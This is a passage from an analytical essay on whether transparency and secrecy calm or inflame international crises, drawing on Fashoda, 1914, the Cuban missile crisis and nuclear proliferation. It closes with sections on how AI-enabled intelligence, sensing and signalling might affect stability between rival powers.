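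The British and French newspapers were much less polite. Finel and Lord argue that a free press on both sides gave "more room for misperception and not less", because papers printed views that no government had authorised and played up belligerent statements. Each side could also follow warlike speeches in the other's parliament. In Paris the British ambassador, Edmund Monson, watched the uproar over Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish army officer wrongly convicted of treason. According to a synopsis of a book about Monson at the bookseller Powell's, he increasingly feared that French leaders would seek a military confrontation with Britain to divert attention from the uproar.

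The British government added to the publicity on 24 October, in the middle of the crisis, by publishing a second collection of diplomatic papers. The Spectator reported that these included a letter in which Marchand said he had occupied the region by order of his government, and the prime minister's account of his latest conversation with the French ambassador. Théophile Delcassé, the French foreign minister, had earlier tried to present Marchand as an emissary of civilisation without official authority. Disowning him as an explorer would have let France back down fairly painlessly, but the published letter made that much harder.

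France ordered Marchand to withdraw on 3 November and got nothing in return. Finel and Lord think the two countries avoided war because the main policymakers shut out the public clamour and kept exchanging messages in secret, and because France accepted a humiliation. They add that without transparency the crisis might never have happened, or might have ended sooner and with less anger. Secrecy could plausibly have reduced the anger, but it is hard to see how it would have prevented the crisis, because both governments wanted the upper Nile and had sent armed men to get it.

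However, the encyclopedia article *Fashoda Affair* says war was never likely, because the French had fewer troops in Sudan and could not match the Royal Navy. Schultz has even used Fashoda as an example of openness easing a crisis, because it helped convince the French that they had to give way. The leading British Liberals publicly backed the government, which showed Paris that Britain was united, while France was visibly divided.

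The evidence about the press is also hard to interpret, because newspapers had an interest in exaggerating their own influence. In *Jingoism, Public Opinion, and the New Imperialism*, the historian Simon Potter examines how newspapers explained their part in Fashoda and other imperial disputes of the 1890s. It seems fairly safe to say that publicity made the French retreat more painful but did not prevent it. It did no lasting damage to relations either, since Britain and France settled their main colonial quarrels in 1904.

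### Germany and Russia before 1914

Nasser and Saddam misread what they saw, but leaders who interpret information correctly can also become more willing to fight because of it. By early 1914 Germans could follow the expansion of Russia's armed forces. A new programme was due to enlarge the peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917. France was openly lending Russia money for railways, some of which would bring Russian troops to the German border faster. In March 1914 the German newspaper *Kölnische Zeitung* caused an uproar by reporting from St Petersburg that Russia would be ready for war in about three years.

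The railways mattered because Germany's plan for a war with both France and Russia was to defeat France in about six weeks, before most of the Russian army could reach the front. By 1917 Russia might be able to move its army too quickly for the plan to work. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany should fight a preventive war while it could still win. Jagow declined, but on 18 July, during the crisis that followed the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, he wrote to the German ambassador in London that Russia would be ready in a few years and would then crush Germany with its numbers. He said he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shrink from a fight if one came.

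This resembles the commitment problem, since Russia could hardly promise not to use its new strength once it had it. But some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Jagow wrote down Moltke's remarks only after the war. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, chancellor in 1914, reportedly admitted in 1918 that the war had been preventive in a certain sense. By then, German leaders had good reason to say they had acted from fear rather than ambition. Before the war, the generals had reason to exaggerate the Russian threat because they wanted a larger army. Moltke had also called for war "the sooner the better" in December 1912, before the Russian programme was settled, so the programme cannot have been the only source of his views.

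Historians disagree about how much Germany's fear of Russian growth mattered. Fritz Fischer, writing in the 1960s, put Germany's ambition to become a world power at the centre of his account. Mark Hewitson argues that German leaders were more confident than afraid. Others think Bethmann Hollweg took a calculated risk, hoping to break up the alliance against Germany without a general war but preferring war in 1914 to war in 1917. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spreads responsibility among several governments. Jagow's letter of 18 July is the best evidence for the fear, because he wrote it before anyone needed an excuse for defeat. Russian growth probably helps explain why German leaders accepted a risk in 1914 that they had avoided during the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913, but it does not explain why Austria-Hungary and Serbia were quarrelling.

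Secrecy would not necessarily have calmed the Germans. Russia had more than twice Germany's population, and officers who could not see its plans might have imagined worse ones, as the American air force did with Soviet missiles. Secrecy also caused trouble. In the spring of 1914 Russia and Britain agreed to hold secret naval talks, and a spy in the Russian embassy in London told Berlin. German leaders therefore knew that their rivals were drawing closer, and when the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, gave Parliament a misleading denial, they learned that they could not rely on his word.

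German leaders in 1914 were badly informed about Britain's intentions. Lindley notes that Germany was more belligerent because it hoped Britain would stay out, and that the crisis might not have led to a general war if Britain had been clearer. This poor information encouraged German leaders to think they could win, while their rather good information about Russia's growth encouraged them to fight soon. That mix of good and poor information may be why Finel and Lord found the effect of openness in this case unclear.

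### Publicising broken rules

Accurate bad news about one country can also unsettle others that have no quarrel with it. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicising violations of an international rule can weaken the rule. A state that learns how many others are cheating expects less disgrace if it cheats too, and it may also feel it has to cheat to protect itself if a neighbour or an enemy is doing so.

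Their example is the rule against acquiring nuclear weapons. In a simplified version of their model, having nuclear weapons is worth 40 to country B, plus another 50 if its rival has them too, because B can then defend itself. Obeying the rule is worth 60. B will therefore build weapons if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that its rival has them. Suppose the United States discovers that the rival does have them. If it can make the rival give them up, it can safely publish what it knows. If it can't, and B's estimate is still below 40 per cent, it does better to keep quiet, because publishing would raise that estimate to 100 per cent and lead B to build weapons too.

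Carnegie and Carson's mathematical model covers only the need for self-protection. They assume that the value of obeying the rule does not depend on how many others obey it, so the model cannot show that widespread cheating makes cheating more respectable. They support that claim with declassified American documents.

They examine 13 secret nuclear programmes that were active after 1967, and find that the United States hid what it knew about five: those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In each case American officials thought they could not stop the programme and feared that other countries would copy it. By 1969 they had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September Nixon and Golda Meir reached an understanding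 that Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons. The State Department had warned in a memo that if Israel's bomb became known, other countries able to build one would be more likely to want their own and less likely to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Washington had more leverage over South Korea, because it could threaten the country's loans, military aid and protection. American officials quietly told possible suppliers about the nuclear weapons programme and leaked the story to newspapers. Seoul suspended the programme in December 1976.

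The theory fits all 13 cases, although Carnegie and Carson concede that the concealment of Pakistan's programme had other sufficient explanations. They answer the objection that the United States was simply protecting its friends by noting that Iraq and India were not allies. Their evidence is good on what American officials feared, but it cannot show that the fears were correct. A partial test came in July 1970, when The New York Times reported that the US government assumed Israel had the bomb or its parts. The newspaper said officials were especially worried about the effect on India, Japan and Sweden. Sweden had already ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Japan did so in 1976. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but its rivalry with China is a more likely reason than Israel. This does not refute Kissinger, though, because a newspaper report is less alarming than an official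 announcement.

Hiding violations can also do harm, as Carnegie and Carson acknowledge. If B knows that the United States conceals some violations, American silence no longer reassures it. If B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival has a hidden programme, it will build weapons even if the rival has none. An enforcer known to publish everything could have prevented this, because B could have taken its silence as evidence that there was no programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how far Iraq's weapons programme had advanced while Washington kept quiet. Carnegie and Carson think that fears raised by such concealment may have led governments to give international inspectors stronger powers.

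### What could better analysis do?

Better analysis could help most with noise. In the example of the selective newspapers, an analyst who knew what share of each kind of statement they printed could work back from the 8 threats and 4 conciliatory statements in print to the true figures of 10 and 20. Analysts can also find out which politicians actually decide policy and give less weight to the others. Governments have some practice at this. 1914-1918-online cites Dominik Geppert's study of the "press wars" between Britain and Germany over almost two decades before 1914. The two governments stayed at peace throughout that period despite the hostility in print. The main obstacle is that the leader who receives the analysis may disregard it, as Nasser did when his own chief of staff told him that the Israeli troops were not there.

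When a state fears a rival's rise, better analysis can help prevent a war only if the fear is exaggerated. In the earlier example of a prize that pays out over ten years, concessions can keep the peace if the rising side's chance of winning will reach 0.68, but not if it will reach 0.7. A better estimate can therefore prevent a war if the other side expects 0.75 and the truth is 0.65, and can start one if those numbers are reversed. A more accurate count of Russian railways in 1914 might have weakened or strengthened Moltke's case for war. A believable limit on what Russia would do with its new army would have been more useful, but no intelligence service could have supplied one.

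Analysis helps least when the problem is public pressure. Delcassé understood that the French position at Fashoda was hopeless, but he had to find a way to withdraw while the French public watched. A good analyst in London might have noticed that he needed an excuse, but the British government refused to negotiate until Marchand had left, and it had just published the letter that spoiled his best excuse.

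## Is peace easier to make in secret?

During the Fashoda crisis of 1898, British and French policymakers exchanged private messages while newspapers in both countries published angry coverage. By 1918, many people blamed secret diplomacy for war. On 8 January that year, President Woodrow Wilson gave Congress a programme for ending the First World War, reproduced in the National Archives' *President Woodrow Wilson's 14 Points (1918)*. In its first point, he called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at", with no private understandings between governments afterwards.

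Wilson was responding partly to the Bolsheviks, who had begun publishing secret agreements from the Russian government's files about two weeks after they seized power. One of the agreements was Sykes-Picot, in which Britain and France planned to divide the Arab lands of the Ottoman Empire between them (Marx Memorial Library, *Sykes-Picot (1916) and revelation of the Secret Treaties (1917)*). Trotsky (1917), in *Publication of the Secret Treaties*, called secret diplomacy a weapon of a propertied minority that had to deceive the majority.

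The alliances made before 1914 are better evidence for Wilson's view than Sykes-Picot, which the two governments signed in 1916, too late to have caused the war. Harold Nicolson, a former British diplomat, points out in *Diplomacy* (1939) that neither the French nor the Russian people knew the terms of an alliance that could commit them to fight. But this secrecy probably misled voters more than enemies. German generals had planned for years to fight France and Russia together, which they could do without knowing the treaty's terms.

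### Open policy, private negotiation

Nicolson thought Wilson had confused policy, which a democracy should control, with negotiation, which it should leave to professionals. The Treaty of Versailles was an open covenant, since the governments published its terms before ratifying it. But Wilson negotiated much of it in his study with the British and French prime ministers, while an armed American marine kept out even Wilson's colleagues.

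The Council on Foreign Relations defends Wilson, saying he always understood that negotiations had to be confidential and objected only to secret agreements. If so, he chose his words badly, because he promised in the first of his Fourteen Points that diplomacy would proceed "always frankly and in the public view".

Nicolson's best argument for privacy is that voters take time to accept what negotiators already know. By January 1919 financial experts had convinced David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, that very large German reparations would hurt Britain too. Nicolson estimates that the British public took another 18 months to agree, and the French public five years. But Lloyd George was already negotiating in private, and he still faced pressure from voters because he had to publish the result. The talks also excluded Germany, so they are poor evidence that secrecy helps enemies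 compromise.

### A rule against secret treaties

The League of Nations, founded in 1920, tried to put Wilson's idea into law. Article 18 of its Covenant required members to register every new treaty with the League, which would publish it, and said that no treaty would be binding until it was registered. Donaldson (2017), in *The Survival of the Secret Treaty*, traces this last provision to Wilson himself.

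France and Belgium got around the rule within months. In September 1920 they concluded a military agreement, then registered only the letters in which they approved it. The head of the League's secretariat decided he had to accept their assurance that the agreement contained nothing contrary to the Covenant.

The United Nations has a weaker rule, under which a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body. Such a treaty can still be binding, as Deeks explains in *Introduction to the Symposium on Megan Donaldson*. She also finds that the secret agreements that have come to light mostly comply with international law, and suggests that government lawyers are partly responsible. Agreements that are still secret may comply less often.

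### The promise about Turkey

The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis had a public part and a secret part. On 26 October 1962 Khrushchev suggested that he could withdraw the Soviet missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. That afternoon Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, and pressure on Kennedy to attack grew.

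Kennedy answered the first offer in a formal letter, pledging not to invade if the Soviets removed the missiles under verification. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. In his report to Moscow, published by the National Security Archive, Dobrynin wrote that he had asked about Turkey. Robert Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty, but needed four or five months and could say nothing about it in public. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

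Nine American officials, not including Vice-President Johnson, knew about the promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, according to Burr and Nuti in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The nine agreed to tell nobody else, and Robert Kennedy was to warn Dobrynin that any Soviet reference to the promise would cancel it. Kennedy also refused to accept a written version. Allison recounts in *Cuban Missile Crisis Proved Compromise Is Key* that Kennedy told Dobrynin his word was sufficient.

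Secrecy mattered to Kennedy mainly because of NATO, whose council had formally approved the missiles in Turkey. Six of his advisers later wrote in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that a public promise to remove them would have looked like a frightened concession at an ally's expense. Kennedy also had to consider voters, since congressional elections were ten days away.

Khrushchev had less to gain from secrecy, since a public trade would have made his retreat look more like a bargain. But Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen pointed out that a private promise still gave Khrushchev something to show the other Soviet leaders. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* quotes a private letter of 28 October in which Khrushchev told Kennedy he understood the "delicacy" of discussing Turkey openly.

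Khrushchev also had some reason to trust an unwritten promise. Kennedy could remove the missiles on his own authority, unlike Wilson, who needed the Senate to approve the Treaty of Versailles and failed to get its consent. If Kennedy had broken his word, Khrushchev could have revealed the promise and embarrassed him before the 1964 election. This threat had limits because the White House could always deny an oral assurance, as Holland (2005) notes in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*.

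### Did the secret promise end the crisis?

The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, in comments reprinted by the National Security Archive, argue that the threat of force and the promise succeeded together, but that the threat alone might have failed. They find it remarkable that Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin an American attack would probably bring Soviet retaliation in Europe. Admitting this weakened his threat but also showed that the Kennedys wanted a way out, and the president would probably not have said it on television.

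The promise may not have caused Khrushchev's retreat, however. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali concluded from Soviet records that he had already decided to give way when Dobrynin's report arrived. If so, the promise only made the retreat easier to accept.

It is also uncertain whether Kennedy needed secrecy. In 1987 his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, revealed that Kennedy had prepared a fallback in which the UN secretary-general would publicly propose trading the missiles. Kennedy might therefore have accepted an open trade rather than go to war, though Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, finds the documents inconclusive about what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had held out. Secrecy at least spared Kennedy whatever harm an open trade would have done him.

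### Keeping the secret from friends

Rusk and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told Congress there had been no deal. Washington was also removing Jupiters from Italy, and in January 1963 the Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, asked Kennedy and McNamara directly whether there had been a deal. Both denied it. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, reported from Rome that almost everyone he had met believed in a secret agreement. The denials evidently did not convince the Italians, but it may have been enough that the Italians had no proof.

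The secrecy also made the promise harder to carry out. State Department officials who did not know about the promise prepared a memorandum against removing the missiles any time soon. Others had to persuade Turkey, whose defence minister feared his country might lose confidence in the United States, by offering submarine patrols in the Mediterranean and earlier delivery of fighter aircraft. When the missiles came down in 1963, the department did not want officials to help photographers. But it also advised against stopping people from photographing the trucks, because doing so would have created too much "mystery", according to the National Security Archive.

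In the longer term, the secrecy led Americans to learn the wrong lesson from the crisis. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022) reports that the Pentagon studied the crisis without knowing about the missile trade and drew wrong conclusions. Sorensen admitted only in 1989 that he had edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir to remove what he called a "very explicit" account of the deal. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) describes how the secrecy also harmed Stevenson, the ambassador to the UN. He had argued for a trade during the crisis, and afterwards a magazine accused him of wanting to appease Moscow. Kennedy, who had made the trade himself, let the accusation damage Stevenson.

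Leslie Gelb, a former Pentagon official, argued in Foreign Policy in 2012 that the belief that Kennedy won without conceding anything had distorted American policy ever since. He told WNYC Studios that in Vietnam it had led American leaders to refuse to compromise with the North. Stephen Sestanovich, a former American diplomat, rejects this account. Gelb probably overstates the effect, since Kennedy signed a nuclear test ban with Moscow within a year and later presidents negotiated limits on missiles. American leaders also had other reasons to fear looking weak in Vietnam. The Pentagon study is firmer evidence, because the people who wrote it were trying to learn from the crisis and did not know how it had ended.

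### Giving way without humiliation

Fearon's idea of audience costs implies that a leader who wants others to believe a threat should make it in public. Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) adds that the target has an audience too. According to the summary of his argument in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025), a public threat can make conceding politically damaging for the target, which makes a peaceful concession harder.

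A simplified version with invented figures shows how a less believable threat can work better. Suppose A threatens B. B loses 50 if it concedes. If it resists, it loses 100 in a war if the threat is real, and nothing if A is bluffing. B will therefore concede if it thinks the threat is more than 50 per cent likely to be real. If the threat is public, conceding also humiliates B, which adds 30 to its loss, so B will concede only if it is more than 80 per cent sure. Now suppose 60 per cent of private threats are real, and 75 per cent of public ones, because public bluffs are riskier. B concedes to the private threat but resists the public one, which leads to war 75 per cent of the time.

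Privacy would not help if B lost only 20 from the humiliation, because B would then also give in to the public threat. It would also fail if private bluffing became so common that fewer than half of private threats were real.

The Cuban settlement partly fits Kurizaki's argument. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that he needed an answer the next day, but both men agreed to treat this as "a request, and not an ultimatum". Khrushchev was still publicly humiliated, because Kennedy had announced his main demand on television. The argument fits Kennedy's concession better. Khrushchev had openly demanded the removal of the Jupiters, and Kennedy was willing to agree only in secret.

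### What moved the White House?

Kurizaki's argument shows that private threats could work, but not that officials take them seriously. Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min tested whether officials do in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), using more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. They used statistical learning methods to classify Soviet public statements, Soviet private statements and the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve, then examined which statements and actions changed those assessments.

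Soviet actions had the largest effect, followed by private statements, while public statements had a smaller and noisier effect. This fits Fearon's view that deeds persuade better than words, but goes against the idea that publicity makes words persuasive. Officials in Washington heard a constant stream of Soviet speeches, and a private message to an ambassador may have been a clearer sign of what Moscow wanted.

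The result comes from a single crisis in which Khrushchev had repeatedly set public deadlines and let them pass, so American officials had good reason to discount his speeches. He also had no voters to punish him for bluffing, so the study does not show how Moscow would have weighed a public threat from an American president. Diplomats may also save private messages for serious moments, and the seriousness of those moments could then explain some of the effect.

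Gyarmathy and Lukyanov model two groups that meet repeatedly, each unsure whether the other is peaceful. Suppose a peaceful group gets 1 from mutual peace, 0.5 from attacking a peaceful neighbour and 0 if both attack, and loses 1 if it stays peaceful and the neighbour attacks. It will stay peaceful only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the neighbour will too. A private reassurance that requires a sacrifice from the sender can provide enough confidence to prevent some conflicts, though it does not shorten those that start. But private messages can also leak, and publicity can lock in peace after a success or distrust after a failure. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer private channels unless the public is likely to rally around one visible success.

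### Soviet pilots over Korea

Governments can also fight in secret. From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft over North Korea in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. Moscow denied their involvement. American intelligence heard the pilots speaking Russian on the radio, but Washington also kept their role secret.

Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that the two governments were in effect cooperating to stop the war from spreading. If American voters had known that Russians were killing American airmen, they might have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union. Paul Nitze, a senior State Department official at the time, later gave much the same reason for the silence. Secrecy also restricted the fighting directly, because Stalin kept his pilots away from the sea and the front line so that the Americans would not capture one.

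This is good evidence of what American officials feared, but less clear evidence that publicity would have widened the war. Both governments badly wanted to avoid fighting each other openly, and Washington might have resisted public pressure. Secrecy may also have made it easier for Stalin to send the pilots, since a government that can fight without admitting it may join wars it would otherwise stay out of.

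### Secret allies

In Korea each government knew what the other was doing. A secret alliance is more dangerous because the rival does not know about it. In the earlier bargaining example, no deal was possible when A put its chance of winning at 0.75 and B put A's chance at 0.45. This disagreement could arise if each side had a secret ally. If only A had one, B would still put A's chance at 0.6 and concede up to 70 of the 100 in dispute. A would accept 65 or more, so they could agree.

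Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub tested this idea in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016). Historians now know about many alliances that were hidden from rivals at the time, and these provide a rare way to measure private information about strength. Bas and Schub found that conflict was more likely when secret alliances gave both sides reason to be optimistic. This supports the view that ignorance of a rival's strength can cause war, a view that studies based on the balance of power could test only indirectly.

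However, a government that expects a war has more reason to look for a secret ally, so the danger of war may have led to some of these alliances, rather than the other way round. A government can also reveal its ally to get better terms, as Castlereagh did in 1815 and Bismarck in 1887, so the alliances that stay secret may be mostly those whose members want to surprise someone.

### What concealment costs

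Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that peaceful states can reassure others more easily because hostile states weaken their plans by hiding them. Preparing an aggressive policy requires many people to communicate, and outsiders may find out. A government can reduce this risk by telling fewer people and watching them more closely, but its plans will then be worse. Russia's plans arguably suffered in this way in 2022, when many of its units reached the Ukrainian border without knowing they were about to fight.

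Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a government is planning an attack. Hearing nothing would lower its estimate to 28 per cent if such a plan would become public 10 per cent of the time, but to 8 per cent if it would become public 80 per cent of the time. An open government can therefore reassure its neighbours to some extent just by behaving normally.

Yoder and Spaniel illustrate the argument with Germany's efforts to reassure other powers in July 1914. The case also shows that a calm appearance can be dangerously misleading. Early that month, Germany privately promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and the Kaiser then left on his usual summer cruise. The less likely observers are to hear about a plot, the less silence should reassure them, but they can overestimate their chance of hearing about it.

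### Keeping secrets with an inspector

Governments that discover a violation of an international rule often hesitate to publish the evidence, because publishing it helps to stop the violator but may also reveal how they found out. Carnegie and Carson call this a "disclosure dilemma" in *Secrets in Global Governance*. Kennedy won support for his position by publicly displaying the photographs from Cuba, but the CIA complained in a memorandum of March 1963 that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

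Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organisation can help by taking a government's evidence in confidence and using it without publishing it. They use archives, interviews and statistics, on subjects from war crimes to trade, to argue that organisations that can protect secrets receive more of them. This reverses the usual view that such bodies help states cooperate by spreading information.

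At a closed meeting in February 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency showed its governing board American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The board demanded an inspection. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sharing the photographs in confidence got the evidence to the board but could not make North Korea comply.

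The arrangement also gives power to states with good intelligence, which can expose their rivals and protect their friends. The organisation has to keep secrets for the states it inspects as well, which is hard to promise after the CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

### Talks, terms and commitments

Private talks, hidden terms and undisclosed commitments carry different risks, though arguments about secret diplomacy often treat them as one practice. Private talks are the easiest to defend because they let negotiators admit fears and test concessions, and the public can still judge an agreement once the governments publish it.

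When terms are secret, the public and allies cannot make that judgement. Secret terms can still help to end a crisis if both adversaries know the whole bargain, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did. The people who were not told may be harmed later, by trusting a false account of how the crisis ended or by losing a protection they thought they had.

An undisclosed commitment to fight does more to cause war, because the state that doesn't know about it is the one that must decide whether to resist. That state may refuse an offer it would have accepted if it had known who it would be fighting.

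Some agreements combine these dangers. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union published a non-aggression treaty but hid a protocol that divided much of Eastern Europe between them. The Soviet Union, still a League member, was bound by Article 18. Both governments knew exactly what they had agreed, and Germany invaded Poland nine days after the signing.

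## Would AI-enabled transparency calm or inflame rival powers?

Like most secret plans, the German–Soviet bargain of 1939 left traces in telegrams, travel and troop movements. AI lets an intelligence service search far more of these traces than its analysts could read. That helps when the problem is a lack of information, but the attacks of 1941 and 1973 surprised Stalin and Israel's leaders even though they had plenty of information.

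### What is in use and what is only proposed

The US military began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out vehicles and buildings in aerial footage, and in 2025 NATO bought a later version that combines several kinds of intelligence. Language models can also translate and summarise intercepted messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a promotional video by the software company Palantir in which a language model advises an officer beside surveillance footage of a tank.

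Outsiders know little about how well AI tools for foreign policy work. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 publications and found only 12 that evaluate such tools. The most consequential systems are the least visible because governments hide their most sensitive uses and their suppliers have commercial reasons to say little.

Other uses are still mostly proposals. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) considers software that would look for secret nuclear programmes in satellite images and unusual trade patterns. It leaves open whether detection can keep up with concealment, since AI helps both and monitoring agencies are slow to change.

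*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) mentions the Soviet RYaN project, an early attempt to forecast an adversary's moves. A modern system would have far more data, but very few wars to learn from. Pozniak and Sania add that nobody can observe what a government would have done in other circumstances. A forecasting model could therefore build a good record by predicting peace every day.

### Which of the old conditions does AI meet?

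AI is most useful for counting weapons. The Air Force could defend its claim of a missile gap because the U-2 had left so much Soviet territory unphotographed. Software that searches images of a whole country makes such a claim harder to defend. It also speeds up analysis, which matters more now that images arrive electronically and human review is often the slowest step.

Warning of attack is harder to improve. False alarms far outnumber attacks, so more reports of the same troop movements add little unless they show something an exercise would not. Combining independent sources can supply such evidence. The American agencies lowered their estimate of Soviet missiles in 1961 because a spy's reports matched satellite film. If one AI model had summarised both, the agreement might have come from the model. Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allies using the same suppliers could all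 make the same mistake.

Software also can't make leaders act on warnings. It might have flagged the message that Israeli Military Intelligence held back on the eve of the 1973 war, but Eli Zeira, the agency's director, could have ignored the software.

Easier forgery mainly harms disclosure. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50 per cent chance of an attack, and that convincing pictures of preparations would appear 80 per cent of the time if one were coming. If forgers could produce such pictures only 5 per cent of the time when no attack was coming, seeing them would raise the estimate to 94 per cent. If forgers could do it 40 per cent of the time, the estimate would rise to only 67 per cent. Pictures from several competing satellite companies would still be persuasive, but the credibility of a leaked recording or document would depend more on its publisher's reputation, which was already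 the difficulty after Iraq.

| What happened | What it depended on | Does AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs ended the bomber and missile gaps | Large weapons, and officials who accept the count | Mostly, for the count |
| Pairs of states with satellites had fewer serious disputes | Visible preparations, and attackers who need surprise | For armies, but not for cyberattacks |
| Satellites made missile limits checkable | Breaches that are slow and easy to photograph | For data centres, but not for what a model can do |
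| Warnings failed in 1941 and 1973 | Evidence that rules out a bluff, and leaders who act on it | Perhaps the evidence |
| Disclosure weakened Russia's pretexts in 2022 | Claims that outsiders trust or can check | Easier checking of pictures, but easier forgery too |
| A secret promise eased the end of the Cuban crisis | Leaders who can concede unseen | No, it makes secrets harder to keep |
| Russia's growth made German leaders readier to fight in 1914 | A believable limit on how Russia would use its strength | No |

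Openness has made crises worse by adding noise, revealing accurate bad news and putting public pressure on leaders. AI can plausibly reduce only the noise. An analyst could use a good model to read every speech in a foreign parliament and work out which speakers matter. But the same model would also give a more accurate picture of a rival's growing strength and expose a leader's private concessions to the public sooner.

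### Could better sensors invite a nuclear first strike?

A nuclear power deters attack if enough of its weapons would survive to hit back. Missiles on trucks and submarines have relied on being hard to find. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could make it much easier to locate warheads, long-range missiles and submarines. It adds that fast autonomous weapons might destroy command posts before anyone could order retaliation.

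A government with that ability could use it both to see an attack coming and to plan one of its own. Carl Kaysen's 1961 outline of a small surprise attack depended on this kind of knowledge. Even if the rival is not helpless, fear of losing its missiles may lead it to scatter them in a crisis or prepare to fire them early, and either step looks like preparation for an attack.

The first reasons to doubt that a nuclear first strike would succeed are that the targets are hardened and numerous. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a study of weapons that approach their targets by way of orbit, calls it extremely hard to imagine an attack destroying a large fraction of American nuclear forces. The United States has hundreds of hardened silos, bombers it can disperse and submarines that patrol undetected. Finding a silo doesn't help an attacker, because silos are protected by concrete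 and their locations are already known.

A hidden force is also safer when it has more launchers. If an attacker can find and destroy each mobile launcher 95 per cent of the time, and its failures are independent, it has a 36 per cent chance of destroying all 20 launchers in a small force but only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all 100 in a larger one. Assuming independence favours the defender, since one new method of tracking might expose every launcher. But a hidden flaw in that method might also save them all, and the attacker could not test for it without starting the war.

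If 20 launchers move among 80 decoys and an attacker can't tell which are real, it needs five times as many weapons. AI might identify the decoys by comparing months of heat, radio and movement data, but researchers have repeatedly fooled image-recognition models with small changes to a picture or object. Neither side can be sure whether the decoys will work, which should make an attacker cautious.

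Replacing a weapon that an enemy has learned to find takes a long time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the boat is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up science, a rival might discover a way to track such submarines long before anyone could redesign them.

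Command is more vulnerable than weapons, even in a country with a large arsenal, because there are far fewer leaders and command posts to destroy. The study of orbital weapons describes how the United States protects its command with aircraft from which leaders can keep operating and procedures for ordering a launch before enemy warheads land. Satellites detect a missile's hot plume within about a minute, but little time remains to judge what it means. *Out of the Loop Again* considers automated retaliation, as in the Soviet Dead Hand system, and AI that would make early warning more accurate. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was wrong. A government that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war may give an officer like Petrov less opportunity to question a warning.

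The replies are fairly strong for the United States and Russia but weaker for a country with a few dozen mobile missiles. Such a country's fear of losing its missiles could start a war even if they were safe.

### Proving that one will not abuse a lead

A rival can also watch AI development itself. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not threaten their survival if powerful AI gave it a decisive lead over them. They are not certain that such a lead is possible, as it would require protection from nuclear retaliation, among other things. But a government that expects the United States to gain one might start a preventive war.

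In the model, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and B then decides whether to attack before A gets its lead. Suppose war would cost each side 30, and an aggressive A would gain 80 by abusing its lead, at a cost of 100 to B. Without a useful signal, B attacks if it thinks A is more than 30 per cent likely to be aggressive.

Costly signals such as spending money up front can show resolve in an ordinary crisis, but they don't help A reassure B here, because an aggressive A would pay more than a restrained one. A restrained A would pay at most 30 to avoid the war, while an aggressive A would pay up to 110, since it would avoid the war and then gain another 80.

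A penalty that A suffers only if it abuses its lead can work if it is at least 80. B still does not learn which kind of state A is, but it no longer needs to know. Audience costs are unlikely to be that large, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish such a powerful country. Patell and Guest therefore consider putting something valuable in escrow. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host country could destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But a loss that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country with powerful AI, and a later government may want different things.

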